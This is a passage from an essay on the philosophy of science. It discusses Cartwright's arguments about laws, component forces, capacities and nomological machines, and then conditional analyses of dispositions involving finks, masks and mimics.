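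She also objects that Creary's method invents a new influence wherever two causes combine, and she wants experimental evidence for each new thing a theory introduces. *Do the Laws of Physics State the Facts?* illustrates the difficulty with the carbon atom, whose ground state has five energy levels. Physicists derive them in three stages. They first treat the repulsion between electrons as an average, which gives a single level. They then correct for the actual repulsion, which splits this level into three. Finally, they include the interaction between each electron's spin and its motion around the nucleus, which splits the lowest of the three levels into three.

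The atom therefore has five levels, and the lowest of the three from the second stage is not among them. So the electrical forces in the atom do not produce three levels as part of the total effect, because at least one of those levels doesn't occur. Quantum theory guarantees only that there would have been three levels if the electrical forces had been the only ones at work.

Spurrett replies that the example adds nothing new, since anyone who sets the spin interaction to zero gets the three levels back. That only confirms a counterfactual Cartwright already accepts. A follower of Creary could make the better reply that the calculation adds the potential for the electrical repulsion to the potential for the spin interaction, then derives the levels from the total rather than adding levels together. The potentials could be the real influences, with quantum mechanics supplying the law of action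 that turns them into levels. In that case, the example counts against Mill's idea of parts much more than against Creary.

### Components or resultants

If two component forces together are enough to move a sphere, and their resultant is also enough, the motion seems to have one complete cause too many. Wilson concludes that we must reject one kind of force, and she rejects the components. She says that F = ma refers to a single force and that people often feel only one. For example, a rider on a spinning fairground ride feels a single push against the wall, not gravity plus something else.

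Rowbottom agrees that component and resultant forces can't both be real, but he rejects the resultant. He argues that the way an equation is usually written is a poor guide to what it means, and in any case at least one popular university textbook explicitly writes the force in Newton's second law as a sum.

Dethier, in *Forces in a true and physical sense*, adds that the total force depends on the frame of reference, because those who believe in it identify it by the acceleration a body actually has. Relative to the ground, a falling stone accelerates towards the centre of the Earth. In a frame that takes in the whole solar system, the stone also shares the Earth's much smaller acceleration towards the Sun, so its total acceleration is slightly different and the pull of the Earth is only one component of the force. If total forces are the real ones, the real force on the stone changes with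 the choice of frame, which is hard to believe of a cause.

In *The Composition of Forces*, Massin tries to keep both component and resultant forces without the extra cause. He identifies the resultant with the component forces that do not prevent each other from accelerating the body. For the third pair of spheres, that would be the 2.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ newtons of repulsion left after gravity offsets the rest.

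The case for component forces being real is fairly strong. Anyone predicting what the charged spheres will do has to start from the two force laws, and Dethier's point about frames makes the total force look more artificial than its components. But this is a judgement about how to interpret Newton's physics, and Rowbottom remarks that physicists can do every calculation correctly without making it.

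### One law for everything

Another way to avoid the problem is to write a single law for bodies that have both mass and charge, instead of combining separate laws. For the spheres, such a "super law" would give the net repulsion as F = (kqq′ − Gmm′)/r². It gives the correct force for all three pairs, including zero for the second, without using component forces.

*Do the Laws of Physics State the Facts?* gives several reasons why this isn't enough. For many combinations of causes, scientists can explain what happened even though nobody has a super law, and sometimes there is no good evidence that one exists. A super law may also explain very little. For example, "All carbon atoms have five energy levels" doesn't explain the five levels in a particular experiment. Dretske made a similar complaint about regularities.

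Some super laws explain a great deal. General theorems about symmetry in quantum mechanics predict the pattern of energy levels in carbon and show that it is part of a much more general pattern. Cartwright accepts this, but thinks such an explanation leaves out how the pattern comes about in carbon, which requires the separate account of electrical repulsion and spin. The combined formula for the spheres has the same limitation. It contains the term Gmm′ because bodies with mass attract each other, but someone who knew only the formula would not know why the term was there. Breaking the formula into its terms to explain this brings back the question of what each term describes.

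### Spurrett's criticism

Spurrett accepts that fundamental laws seldom describe what actually happens, but denies that this makes them false. He thinks Cartwright's argument wrongly assumes that a law must either describe actual outcomes or be false. The law of gravitation gives only the gravitational force on a body. To work out how the body will move, we also need Newton's second law and the other forces acting on it. When the spheres drift apart, gravity is still pulling them together but a stronger force is pushing them apart, so their movement doesn't contradict the law of gravitation.

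In his best example, a body with mass and charge hangs motionless above the ground because an electric force exactly balances its weight. Someone who believes in component forces can explain why it doesn't fall. But if only the resultant force is real, and it is zero, then apparently no forces are acting and there is nothing to explain it with.

Wilson replies that a force of zero is different from no force, and that the zero, together with Newton's second law, explains why nothing moves. This is true, but it doesn't explain why the resultant is zero, which depends on both gravity and the charge. She also considers two arm wrestlers who are pushing hard but evenly. The total force on their hands is zero, as it was before the contest began, yet the situation has changed, because if one of them lets go, the other's hand will hit the table. She suggests that the change might be in potential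 energy, which would avoid the need for component forces. The balanced spheres make that suggestion harder to accept. Their gravitational and electric potential energies also add up to zero at every distance, so neither the total energy nor the total force distinguishes them from spheres with no forces between them. Wilson could separate the two energies, but it would then be odd to refuse to separate the two forces. She might do better to appeal to the charges themselves.

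Spurrett also argues from the way scientists learn about forces. They study masses in near isolation and apply the results to masses in general, and nothing suggests that a mass behaves differently, as a mass, when it also has a charge. Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron by comparing the electric force on tiny charged drops with their weight, which makes sense only if both forces act on the drop at once. Cartwright believes in electrons partly because of the tracks they leave in bubble chambers. Spurrett answers that scientists had to combine forces, in the way Cartwright calls a metaphor, to learn the electron's charge, and that without knowing the charge they could not know what an electron should do in a bubble chamber.

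Spurrett presents his criticism as an attack on the first step of the argument, which ties the truth of a law to what actually happens. But Cartwright was already talking about forces, not movements. In her reply to Creary she says she had taken the resultant force as the thing to explain. She can agree with Spurrett that the law of gravitation is about a force and still insist that no force of that size occurs between charged spheres. His criticism therefore counts against the second step, where she claims that only the resultant occurs. That step is weak, because her direct argument for it refutes only Mill's version of the alternative, and by 1983 she allowed that Creary might be right.

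If component forces are real, the law of gravitation states a fact about all three pairs of spheres, and Cartwright has not shown that it is false. The more modest claim that the law doesn't describe how bodies behave still holds, and Spurrett never disputed it. Their views had also moved closer by the time he wrote. In *The Dappled World* (1999) Cartwright describes a charge as always "contributing" the same force. Spurrett admits that part of their remaining disagreement is over the word "law", which she reserves for regularities and he applies to the tendencies behind them.

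### Laws about powers

Cartwright's essay also contains a proposal for keeping the law of gravitation true. The law could describe a causal power that any two bodies have to produce a force of Gmm′/r², though they "do not always succeed in the exercise of it". On this reading, all three pairs of spheres have the same gravitational power. The uncharged pair exercises it successfully, but the charges in the other two pairs interfere. David Hume held that the distinction between a power and its exercise has no foundation, but Cartwright says it is just the distinction we need.

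This is a dispositional account of the law, and she later developed the idea into her theory of capacities. In 1980, however, she thought adopting it would mean giving up too much. When laws describe facts, philosophers have a detailed account of why a sample of facts supports a law and how the law then helps to predict and explain. On the covering-law model, for instance, explaining an event means showing that it follows from a law and the circumstances. A law about powers needs an equally good account, and Cartwright wrote that "no story I know about causal powers makes a very good start".

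Nothing in the balanced spheres' movement reveals a gravitational power, so the evidence for it has to come from other bodies or from the same spheres without their charge, and such an account has to explain why that evidence carries over. The power must also help explain what happens when its usual effect is missing, and Creary thought it couldn't. He wrote that saying two particles have a power they are not successfully exercising does not even begin to explain how fast they move apart.

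One answer comes from Roy Bhaskar, whom Spurrett follows. Bhaskar distinguished having a tendency, exercising it and fulfilling it. An airliner locked in a hangar has the power to fly at 600 miles an hour but isn't exercising it. An aspirin may do everything that aspirins do without curing the headache, in which case it exercises its tendency without fulfilling it. Gravity between the balanced spheres would likewise be exercised but unfulfilled. This answers Creary's complaint, because a power that is being exercised can help to explain what happens. But if gravity acts between the spheres by exerting a force, this account reintroduces the component forces.

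Wilson proposes an account of powers that doesn't require component forces. She suggests that a law such as Coulomb's describes how a stable disposition shows itself, which may be a force when the charges act alone and something else when other causes are present, though she doesn't say what. Her other proposal, which avoids this question, is that a law about what gravity does alone can help explain a mixed case because a further law, the rule for adding forces, connects the two. This works for the spheres because the rule is known and well tested. Diffusion in an unevenly heated liquid is a harder case, and where nobody has a rule for combining the causes, knowing what each would do alone doesn't tell us what they will do together.

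## Capacities and the arrangements that produce regular behaviour

In 1980 Cartwright doubted that anyone had a good enough account of causal powers to treat the law of gravitation as a law about them. She had her own account by *The Dappled World* (1999). In its third chapter, *Nomological machines and the laws they produce*, she calls these powers capacities and says that they, not laws, are basic. She uses "law" here as regularity theorists do, for a regular association between properties such as mass, position and speed. She thinks such associations are rare, and that when one does hold, it is because things with stable capacities happen to be in the right arrangement and nothing disturbs them.

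### What a nomological machine is

She calls such an arrangement a nomological machine, from the Greek word for law. Pemberton and Cartwright (2014), in *Ceteris paribus laws need machines to generate them*, mention the toaster, which has every element of her definition. Its components, including a lever, a spring and heating wires, each have a stable capacity. For example, the wires get hot when a current runs through them, and the spring pushes back when compressed. The components also need the right arrangement, since the same parts lying loose would not make toast. The machine needs shielding from anything outside that would stop it from working properly, such as a hammer or a bucket of water. It also has to operate repeatedly, because a single operation is not enough for a regularity. If all these conditions hold, toast pops up a few minutes after anyone presses the lever.

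Cartwright's definition of a nomological machine requires an arrangement that is fixed enough, and capacities and an environment that are stable enough, to give regular behaviour. That behaviour need not be precise. She counts her old bicycle as a nomological machine, although nobody could describe exactly what it does.

"Toast follows the pressing of the lever" is therefore a ceteris paribus law, one that holds only other things being equal. Pemberton and Cartwright argue, against critics who complain that "other things being equal" may mean only "except when it doesn't hold", that the phrase must at least refer to the successful operation of some particular machine. They don't claim this is its whole meaning, but it is often the part most worth knowing. The ancient Romans knew that malaria was more common near swamps, and they blamed foul air. The machine that produces this regularity includes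 infected mosquitoes, which breed in swamps and bite people. So spraying a swamp will reduce malaria only if the spray does something like kill the mosquitoes.

Cartwright predicts that we will find a nomological machine behind any regularity that we judge highly reliable and think we understand. This prediction is hard to test, because she allows a simple device as a whole, such as a lever, to count as a machine whose shielding nobody notices. The prediction also seems to have exceptions. For example, all electrons have the same charge, and it isn't obvious what arrangement of parts could produce that regularity.

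### The planets

Kepler found that Mars moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. For Cartwright, the machine that produces this regularity has two components, the Sun and the planet, which have the capacity to attract each other. Newton established the strength of this attraction. He proved that a force that weakens with the square of the distance must act on a planet in such an orbit, and conversely that such a force can produce the ellipse in the right circumstances. Those circumstances include shielding, which means that no third body pulls on the Sun or the planet and nothing else disturbs them.

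The solar system meets this condition only roughly. Other planets pull on Mars, so its path is not quite an ellipse. Astronomers can describe a larger machine that includes the other planets, which makes the predictions more accurate but the description more complicated. Or they can keep the two-body machine and state that the law applies only when no other bodies are present. Kepler's third law, which relates the length of a planet's year to the size of its orbit, has another unstated condition, that the planet's mass is negligible compared with the Sun's. Jupiter has about a thousandth of the Sun's mass, so its year, nearly twelve of ours, is about two days shorter than the law implies.

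By the 1840s Uranus was plainly departing from its calculated orbit. Some astronomers inferred that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 observers found Neptune near the predicted place. The physicist Richard Feynman thought this illustrated the value of a correct law, because if we trust the law, an apparent failure can lead us to something new. Cartwright thinks it illustrates the importance of shielding, because the astronomers' description of the machine was wrong in leaving out a body that was disturbing Uranus.

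Feynman could agree that the description was wrong, and add that only the law told astronomers how to correct it. They had to assume that an unseen planet would attract Uranus just as the known planets did. Cartwright replies that this assumption requires a capacity with a wide range, but not a law that is true everywhere. The discovery fits both readings. An irregular orbit isn't always caused by an unseen body, however. When Mercury strayed from its calculated path, astronomers looked for another planet, which they named Vulcan, but it didn't exist. The error was in Newton's theory, and general relativity corrected it.

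### One capacity, many kinds of behaviour

According to Cartwright's *What makes a capacity a disposition?* (2002), the law of gravitation ascribes to any body with mass a capacity to move other bodies towards itself. This capacity has an exact strength, but whether another body approaches, stays where it is or even moves away also depends on the circumstances.

Philosophers usually tie a disposition to one manifestation, as they tie fragility to breaking. Cartwright prefers the word "capacity" because a capacity has no single manifestation. In *Reply*, which answers three critics of *The Dappled World*, she explains that she also chose the word because other philosophers had used it less and it came with fewer presuppositions. If a disposition need not have a single manifestation, capacities are dispositions too, but very general ones. Gilbert Ryle called such dispositions "highly generic"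 in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He pointed out that while a baker at work is baking, a grocer at work is not "grocing" but selling sugar, weighing tea or wrapping up butter.

Cartwright's first example concerns two electrons, which repel each other. In an arrangement that Towfic Shomar devised, they start at rest inside a cylinder that is open at one end. One electron stays trapped in the cylinder. The repulsion drives the other out through the open end into a magnetic field, which bends its path round into a chamber on the side of the cylinder. With the right dimensions, the electrons finish closer together than they began. (A magnetic field can turn an electron but can't speed it up, so the chamber must also screen out some of the repulsion. Otherwise the electron would have no speed left by the time it was back at its original distance.)

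Her other example is a tax that lowers the price of the thing taxed. Francis Edgeworth noticed that this was possible, and in 1932 Harold Hotelling described a competitive economy in which it happens. Cartwright and Julian Reiss use a version with only two goods. Some invented figures for butter and margarine show how it works.

| | Price buyers will pay for butter | Price buyers will pay for margarine | Price producers need for butter | Price producers need for margarine |
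|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more unit of butter | 1p less | 3p less | 2p more | 1p more |
| One more unit of margarine | 3p less | 10p less | 1p more | 1p more |

Suppose the government taxes producers 17p for each unit of butter. Supply and demand balance again when producers make 11 fewer units of butter and 4 more of margarine. The smaller supply of butter raises the price buyers will pay for it by 11p, but the extra margarine lowers it by 12p, so butter ends up 1p cheaper. Margarine becomes 7p cheaper. If butter were the only good, the same tax would raise its price by nearly 6p.

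In Hotelling's economy the change in the price of butter is tA/D, where t is the tax and D is always positive. A depends on how supply and demand respond to the quantities of both goods, and it can be positive, negative or zero. Cartwright says that the tax has the same capacity in every case, because the same formula and basic principles give all the results. But a power to raise or lower prices might be two capacities rather than one. Peter Menzies similarly asked her how we know that a capacity claim doesn't refer to several different things, and she answered that we find out by empirical research.

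### What makes a capacity scientific

Character traits such as irritability and inaccuracy are also capacities, but highly generic ones. "I am irritable and my husband is inaccurate", Cartwright writes, and her children have seen her irritability on a hundred occasions, in a hundred forms. She thinks an exact science needs a more special kind of capacity. The power that Coulomb's law ascribes to charged bodies differs from irritability in three ways.

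The capacity to attract or repel belongs to a feature, charge, that scientists can identify without waiting for the body to display the capacity. Nobody claims to know of a feature that would reveal Cartwright's irritability other than her being irritable. Coulomb's law also gives the capacity an exact mathematical form and strength. Scientists also have an explicit rule for what happens when it operates along with other capacities, which is to add the forces as vectors and divide the total by the body's mass to get the acceleration.

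Rules of combination differ from one science to another. In an electric circuit, the effect of a resistor depends on how it is connected. Two 6-ohm resistors connected to a 12-volt battery let through 1 ampere if they are end to end and 4 amperes if they are side by side. For more complicated circuits, engineers use theorems to replace the circuit with a simpler equivalent, then calculate the current from that. Economists represent the capacity of a price to affect supply by one equation and its capacity to affect demand by another, and require both to hold at once. Neither capacity ever operates alone, as the force of gravity can, so they are hard to measure separately.

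Concepts and rules have to be developed together, because a concept is useful in an exact science only if a rule works with it. Medieval scholars tried and failed to build a science of motion on the rate at which speed changes with distance. Physics succeeded by using the rate at which speed changes with time.

These requirements partly explain why evidence about a power in one situation should tell us anything about another, a question Cartwright had left open in 1980. Physicists who know a body's charge, the strength of the associated capacity and how that capacity combines with others can predict how the body will behave in an arrangement they have never tried. Someone who knows only that Cartwright is irritable can predict much less. But the prediction about the charged body still depends on the capacity being stable and on nothing else in the new arrangement interfering with it.

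### The banknote

If laws depend on nomological machines, they may hold in fewer places than physicists suppose. *Reduction to the Fundamental*, a lecture on this dispute, quotes Paul Dirac's 1929 claim that physicists already knew the laws underlying a large part of physics and all of chemistry, and that the only difficulty was that the equations were too complicated to solve. His remark illustrates what Cartwright calls fundamentalism, the belief that the basic laws of physics apply to everything everywhere.

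Cartwright (1994), in *Fundamentalism vs the Patchwork of Laws*, argues against this belief with an example from the philosopher Otto Neurath. The wind sweeps a thousand-dollar bill across St Stephen's Square, and someone asks a physicist where it will land. To apply Newton's second law, the physicist needs to know the total force on the bill. Mechanics can model the bill as an unsupported object near the Earth, which gives the force of gravity, but it has no model of what the wind does to the bill.

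Cartwright thinks it begs the question to reply, as most people would, that the wind also exerts a force and that the bill obeys Newton's law even if nobody can do the calculation. We would have good reason to believe this if we had an accurate model of the wind, systematic rules for deriving a force from the model, and correct predictions of the bill's motion. Without these, we are assuming that whatever moved the bill was a force of the right size.

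She thinks Newton's theory is inapplicable rather than false where no model fits, so the banknote doesn't refute it. When the wind blows, gravity's capacity still contributes what it usually would to the banknote's acceleration, whether or not all the other causes are forces. So a capacity may hold in places where the related law doesn't. She gave The Philosophers' Magazine the example of using a magnet to get a pin out from between floorboards. We rely on the magnet's power to attract pins, but we have no model from which to derive the pin's motion.

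Cartwright suggests that the world may be governed by a patchwork of laws, in which different systems of laws hold in different domains and need not be systematically related. Mechanics would be true of motions whose causes fit its models, and the laws of fluid dynamics might govern some of the rest. Aeroplanes, unlike crumpled banknotes, fly reliably because engineers build them to fit models that they know will work.

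The banknote is not an ideal example for Cartwright, because there is good evidence that wind exerts a force. Engineers can put a flat card in a wind tunnel and measure the force on it. The usual drag formula gives a force of about 0.15 newtons on a flat banknote facing a breeze of 5 metres a second, which is about fifteen times the note's weight. But the formula contains a coefficient that engineers must measure for each shape, and a fluttering banknote keeps changing shape. Cartwright can fairly ask what justifies our confidence that Newton's law applies to the whole flight.

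Cartwright's example of optical fibres raises a different difficulty. Pulses of light normally spread out as they travel down a fibre, until they run into each other and the information is lost. With the right fibre and laser, another process narrows the pulses and exactly cancels the spreading. When physicists first tested the idea in 1980, their fibres and lasers happened to suit each other. Someone who saw only these successes might think stable pulses were a general feature of low-loss fibres. The example is a good warning against extending a result beyond the arrangement that produced it. But Cartwright admits that a more general theory of light and matter explains when the pulses are stable and when they spread, so the example supports the fundamentalist.

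### Are the laws local, or only the models?

Hoefer argues in *For Fundamentalism* that the laws hold everywhere and only our ability to model them is limited. A hydrogen atom in a laboratory instrument is much the same as one in your living room, so if a mathematical law governs the first, the simplest hypothesis is that it governs the second too. He complains that Cartwright seems willing to believe in a law only where someone has shown that it holds, which is hardly induction. To convince her that quantum mechanics governs the explosions in a car engine, physicists would have to describe those explosions in quantum terms and do the calculations. Hoefer thinks this demand is unreasonable, because a fundamentalist need not believe that people could ever meet it.

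In a reply printed with Hoefer's essay, Cartwright denies that she restricts a law to cases where someone has shown it to hold. She accepts that a theory applies wherever its concepts can describe every feature relevant to the outcome, inside the laboratory or outside it. But atoms in different places are under different influences, and she argues that it is not a simple hypothesis to suppose that quantum mechanics can represent all these influences because it can represent some. Her condition is a better limit than confining the theory to the laboratory, though it is often hard to know whether a case meets it.

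Hoefer also argues that capacities explain less than equations do. For the hydrogen atom, the exact solution of the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, gives energy levels of −13.6/n² electronvolts, where n is 1, 2, 3 and so on. An electron that drops from the third level to the second should therefore give off 1.89 electronvolts as red light with a wavelength of about 656 nanometres, and hydrogen does emit such light. If we knew only that opposite charges attract, we would expect the electron to fall into the proton.

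He is right that no one could derive these levels from talk of attraction alone. But capacities are still part of the explanation, because physicists must include the electrical attraction in the equation before they can solve it. The solution is also for one proton and one electron with nothing else nearby, a shielded arrangement much like Newton's Sun and planet. Under close examination, the red line is actually several lines, because of effects this equation leaves out.

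Both sides make concessions. Hoefer grants that quantum mechanics has no rules for constructing the right equation for an arbitrary system, and that today's basic theories are not strictly true. He believes in the laws that will one day replace them. He says that if physics could never improve on its current theories, he would have to accept Cartwright's view as the more accurate. Cartwright agreed in her interview with The Philosophers' Magazine that abstract laws might hold beyond the situations we can model, and said that the issue was how big an induction to make. She conceded to her critics that the evidence is not compelling either way, and that she sometimes overstates the case because the idea of a dappled world delights her. She also accepts that there is good evidence for adding forces as vectors, and doubts only that all causes of motion are forces.

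### Can Humeans do without capacities?

A Humean may accept much of what Cartwright says about arrangements and shielding. The obvious way to do so without accepting capacities is to count forces, along with masses and distances, among the particular facts of the Humean mosaic. The law of gravitation can then describe a regularity in the forces and belong to Lewis's best system.

Cartwright thinks this brings capacities back under another name. If "attract" means that one body has actually drawn another towards it, then it is often false that masses attract each other. The law is much more plausible if "attract" means only that one body is pulling on the other, whatever happens as a result, but then the word describes the exercise of a capacity. Many ordinary verbs work this way. Someone can brake without slowing the car, or court a person without winning any affection.

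Cartwright, in *Causal powers*, develops the point with what she calls a caricature theory of mechanics, in which gravity and electric charge are the only powers that affect motion. The theory has three laws:

- A body of mass M contributes GM/r² to the acceleration of another body at a distance r.
- A body with charge q₂ contributes εq₁q₂/(r²m) to the acceleration of a body with charge q₁ and mass m, where ε is a constant.
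- A body's total acceleration is the vector sum of these contributions.

When two charged spheres drift apart, for example, gravity contributes an acceleration of each sphere towards the other, and charge contributes a larger one away from it. If only the total acceleration belongs to the mosaic, none of the three laws describes a regularity in it. A world of charged masses might contain hardly any regularities, because each arrangement might occur only once. An arrangement that occurred twice would be a candidate for a law merely because it was repeated. Yet anyone who used the caricature theory would predict every acceleration correctly.

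Humeans might say that the separate contributions are in the mosaic too. Cartwright admits that philosophers disagree about this for forces, but thinks the claim is implausible in other sciences. For example, the economist Christopher Pissarides treats a worker's wage as a weighted average of the income of the unemployed and the output per worker. If these are £200 and £600 a week, with equal weights, the wage is £400. No one supposes that this wage consists of two real parts, £100 from unemployment and £300 from output.

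She then offers Humeans another option, which is to stop requiring laws to be true. This goes further than Braddon-Mitchell's proposal, on which laws still describe the mosaic, though slightly inaccurately. On this option, laws would be steps in a procedure for inferring some facts in the mosaic from others, and would not describe anything. You would write down the two contributions, add them and predict the acceleration, without claiming that the contributions exist.

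This works in the caricature world only because of four assumptions: each power goes with some feature of the mosaic, such as mass, by which we can recognise it; nothing interferes with the power's exercise; there is a rule for combining all the contributions; and nothing else affects the outcome. Cartwright argues that in the real world at least one of these assumptions often fails. A small earthquake, for example, can disrupt the paths of charges in a particle accelerator. Scientists can often tell that something will interfere, and so avoid a bad prediction. She thinks that to do this they need facts about capacities and interference, which the Humean procedure can't accept as inputs.

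A Humean can answer that an earthquake is part of the mosaic, and that the best system would take account of it even if no existing theory does. Cartwright replies that it isn't enough for facts about interference to depend on facts in the mosaic. The theory would also need general rules for recognising the relevant facts, and successful sciences have far fewer of these than the procedure requires. This is a strong argument about the theories scientists actually use, but it doesn't show that an ideal theory would lack the rules. To hold that an ideal theory would have them, Humeans have to rely on the same hope of a complete physics as Hoefer, who takes no side on whether the fundamental laws are Humean regularities or something more.

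## What it takes to have a disposition

Capacities, and dispositions in general, would trouble Humeans much less if a claim about a disposition were only a claim about what would happen. To call a glass fragile would then mean that it would break if someone struck it. Humeans have their own accounts of such counterfactuals, based on the mosaic and its laws, so they would not need to add a power to the glass. The simple conditional analysis turns this idea into a definition:

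A thing is disposed to do M in S if and only if it would do M if S occurred.

S is the stimulus condition and M is the manifestation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ryle, Goodman and Quine all endorsed this analysis. Because it uses "if and only if", the analysis implies both that everything with the disposition would respond to the stimulus and that everything that would respond has the disposition. Both claims have counterexamples.

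### Wires, poisons and a styrofoam dish

C. B. Martin published the best-known counterexample in 1994, though philosophers had been discussing it for years. A wire is "live" if it is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. Martin imagined a machine, the electro-fink, that makes a dead wire live the instant a conductor touches it. Before it is touched, the wire is dead, even though current would flow if a conductor touched it. So a thing can lack a disposition even though it would respond to the stimulus.

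The machine can also run on a reverse cycle, making a live wire go dead as soon as something touches it. The wire is live as long as nothing touches it, but it would not conduct if touched. So a thing can have a disposition even though it would not respond when triggered. Philosophers now call any factor that adds or removes a disposition in this way a fink.

David Lewis, in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), considered an objection about timing. If the machine takes a moment to cut the power, some current flows first, so the wire has conducted. If it takes no time, the example requires instantaneous causation, and our intuitions about such a strange case may not be worth much. Lewis answered that many dispositions take time to manifest. If the manifestation is a current that flows long enough to electrocute someone, a reverse-cycle fink can be as ordinary as a fast circuit breaker, which cuts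 the current before it has flowed that long.

A mask blocks the manifestation without changing the disposition. In Mark Johnston's 1992 example, protective packing would keep a fragile glass from breaking if someone struck it, but the packing doesn't change the glass itself. Bird's 1998 example is a poison with an antidote. *Teleological Dispositions* describes a version in which the antidote only stops further damage, so the poison is already killing the person who swallowed it but need not succeed. In both examples the thing has the disposition but would not respond, so they refute the same claim as the reverse-cycle fink.

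A mimic produces the behaviour in something that lacks the disposition. In an example that Lewis credits, more or less, to Daniel Nolan, a styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when someone strikes it. The Hater of Styrofoam is within earshot, and he tears the dish apart whenever he hears that sound. The dish isn't fragile, but the analysis counts it as fragile because it would end up broken if someone struck it.

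Masks, at least, are common outside philosophy. People pack glasses for removal vans because the glasses are fragile, and they would have little reason to do so if packing made the glasses no longer fragile.

Sungho Choi defends the simple analysis by denying that these things have the dispositions critics attribute to them. On his view, the packed glass is disposed to break when struck without its packing, and the matching conditional is true, but the glass is not disposed to break when struck. In *Minkish dispositions*, Hájek also denies that finks refute the analysis if we state the disposition in full, as a disposition to give a certain response to a certain stimulus, but he thinks the analysis fails for other reasons. *Teleological Dispositions* objects that if Choi were right, it would be hard to see why so many people have thought the cases were counterexamples.

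### Lewis's repair

Lewis's reply to this kind of defence assumes that dispositions are intrinsic, meaning that they depend on what a thing is like in itself and not on its surroundings. He imagined a sorcerer who is fond of a particular glass and resolves to cast a spell that removes its fragility the moment anyone strikes it. Until then the sorcerer does nothing to the glass, so it is an exact duplicate of the others from the same production line. They are fragile, so it must be too, although it would not break if someone struck it.

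Martin concluded from his examples that dispositions are irreducible. Lewis thought that this was an overreaction and that a better conditional might do the job. His repair uses the causal basis, the property of the glass that would join with the blow to cause the breaking. In the notation of the simple analysis, it comes to this:

A thing x is disposed at time t to do M in S if and only if x has some intrinsic property B at t such that, for some later time t′, if S happened to x at t and x kept B until t′, then S and x's having B would together be an x-complete cause of x's doing M.

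The requirement that x keep B handles the sorcerer case. If someone struck the glass and its molecular structure stayed the same long enough for the blow to take effect, the glass would break, so it counts as fragile now. The causal requirement stops irrelevant properties from serving as B. Suppose a fink would make a tough glass fragile if it were struck. The glass would keep its colour and break, so without the causal requirement its colour could count as the basis of its fragility.

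An "x-complete" cause includes every property of x that contributes to the effect, though it may leave out things in the surroundings. Lewis added this requirement to deal with a glass that has half of what it needs to be fragile and would gain the other half when struck. The half it already has would be one cause of the breaking, but the glass is not yet fragile.

It would be too strong to require that the glass's whole intrinsic character stay the same, though this might seem simpler. As Lewis points out, a glass that kept its whole intrinsic character when struck would never break, because it could not bend, compress or vibrate.

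The repair handles finks but not masks. If someone strikes the packed glass, it keeps its molecular structure throughout, as the definition requires, but it doesn't break. The definition therefore implies that the glass was never disposed to break when struck. *Lewis’ Conditional Analysis of Dispositions Revisited and Revised* (2018) agrees that the repair avoids finks and fails on masks, and proposes a further revision. Mimics are also a problem, because the dish would keep the structure responsible for its sound, and that structure would help to cause its destruction.

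Lewis thought that we can learn from these cases how to describe particular dispositions, but nothing about dispositions in general. Strictly speaking, a poison is something disposed to kill when a person swallows it without its antidote. We could also say that the antidote masks a simpler disposition to kill, but he suspected that these were just two ways of describing the same facts. For the dish, he suggested that being fragile means being disposed to break by a certain direct and standard process, which doesn't include being torn up by someone who hates styrofoam. He didn't think every disposition worked this way. HIV is a lethal virus even though it mostly kills indirectly, by leaving its victims open to other infections.

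The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Lewis's treatment of masks conflicts with his treatment of finks. If the packed glass is disposed to break only when struck without packing, it lacks a disposition that its unpacked duplicate has. Lewis used the sorcerer example to rule out such differences between duplicates. I think the objection succeeds. If the sorcerer's glass is fragile because of its intrinsic properties, the packed glass must be too.

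One possible fix is to add "other things being equal" to the conditional, but critics object that the phrase leaves the claim empty, as they do with ceteris paribus laws.

### A matter of degree

David Manley and Ryan Wasserman gave up the search for a single right conditional in *On linking dispositions and conditionals* (2008). A conditional can misclassify objects even if it describes the stimulus in enough detail to exclude all interference, for example as a drop from exactly one metre onto a surface of a certain hardness, through air of a certain density. They imagine a sturdy concrete block with an Achilles' heel. If it lands on one particular corner, at just the right angle and with just the right force, a chain reaction breaks it. The detailed description might specify exactly that landing, and the block would then satisfy the conditional without being fragile. Likewise, a crystal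 glass might survive the specified landing and still be fragile.

Both examples suggest that a thing's fragility depends on how many kinds of fall would break it. In *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, Vetter sets out and criticises Manley and Wasserman's account, on which something is disposed to do M in S if and only if it would do M in a suitable proportion of S-cases. An S-case is a specific way for the stimulus condition to occur. On this account, the packed glass is fragile because it would break in enough of the cases in which someone strikes it, most of which involve no packing. The concrete block isn't fragile, because the landing that would break it is one among very many.

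Manley and Wasserman's account also allows for degrees. A conditional is either true or false, but one glass can be more fragile than another, which on this account means it would break in a larger share of cases. Some invented figures show how the comparison works and why it depends on more than a count of cases.

| Drop | Weight in a mostly carpeted flat | Weight in a mostly stone-floored kitchen | Champagne glass | Tumbler | Plaster figure |
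|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cm onto carpet | 40% | 5% | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| 1 m onto carpet | 40% | 5% | Breaks | Survives | Breaks |
| 20 cm onto stone | 10% | 50% | Breaks | Breaks | Survives |
| 1 m onto stone | 10% | 40% | Breaks | Breaks | Breaks |

If all four drops have equal weight, the champagne glass breaks in 75 per cent of cases, and the tumbler and the plaster figure in 50 per cent each. With the weights for the flat, the champagne glass breaks in 60 per cent of cases, the tumbler in 20 per cent and the plaster figure in 50 per cent. With the weights for the kitchen, the percentages are 95, 90 and 45 respectively.

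The champagne glass breaks in every case where the tumbler breaks, and in one more, so it is more fragile whichever of these weights we use. The tumbler and the plaster figure break in different cases, so which of them is more fragile depends on the weights. The plaster figure is more fragile by the standards of the flat, and the tumbler is more fragile by the standards of the kitchen.

We can't avoid choosing weights by counting every possible drop, because there are infinitely many. There are as many heights between 0 and 10 centimetres as between 0 and 1 metre, in the sense that they can be paired off one for one, so counting doesn't give a proportion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the need for a non-arbitrary standard of comparison, one that ordinary speakers could be expected to grasp, as a serious difficulty for the account.

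It seems better for the weights to depend on the speaker's purposes than on where the object happens to be. If they depended on location, carrying a tumbler from the flat to the kitchen would make it more fragile without changing the tumbler itself. On the purpose-based view, people who disagree about whether the tumbler is more fragile than the plaster figure may only be using different weights.

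Vetter raises a problem about chance. Suppose a plate has a 99 per cent chance of breaking in each specific kind of drop. On the usual theory of counterfactuals, it would break in a given case only if it breaks in all the closest possible situations of that kind. For every kind of drop, it survives in some of those situations, so the share of cases in which it would break is zero, although it is obviously fragile. Vetter's solution is to describe each case completely, including whether the plate breaks, and then take the share of cases in which it does.

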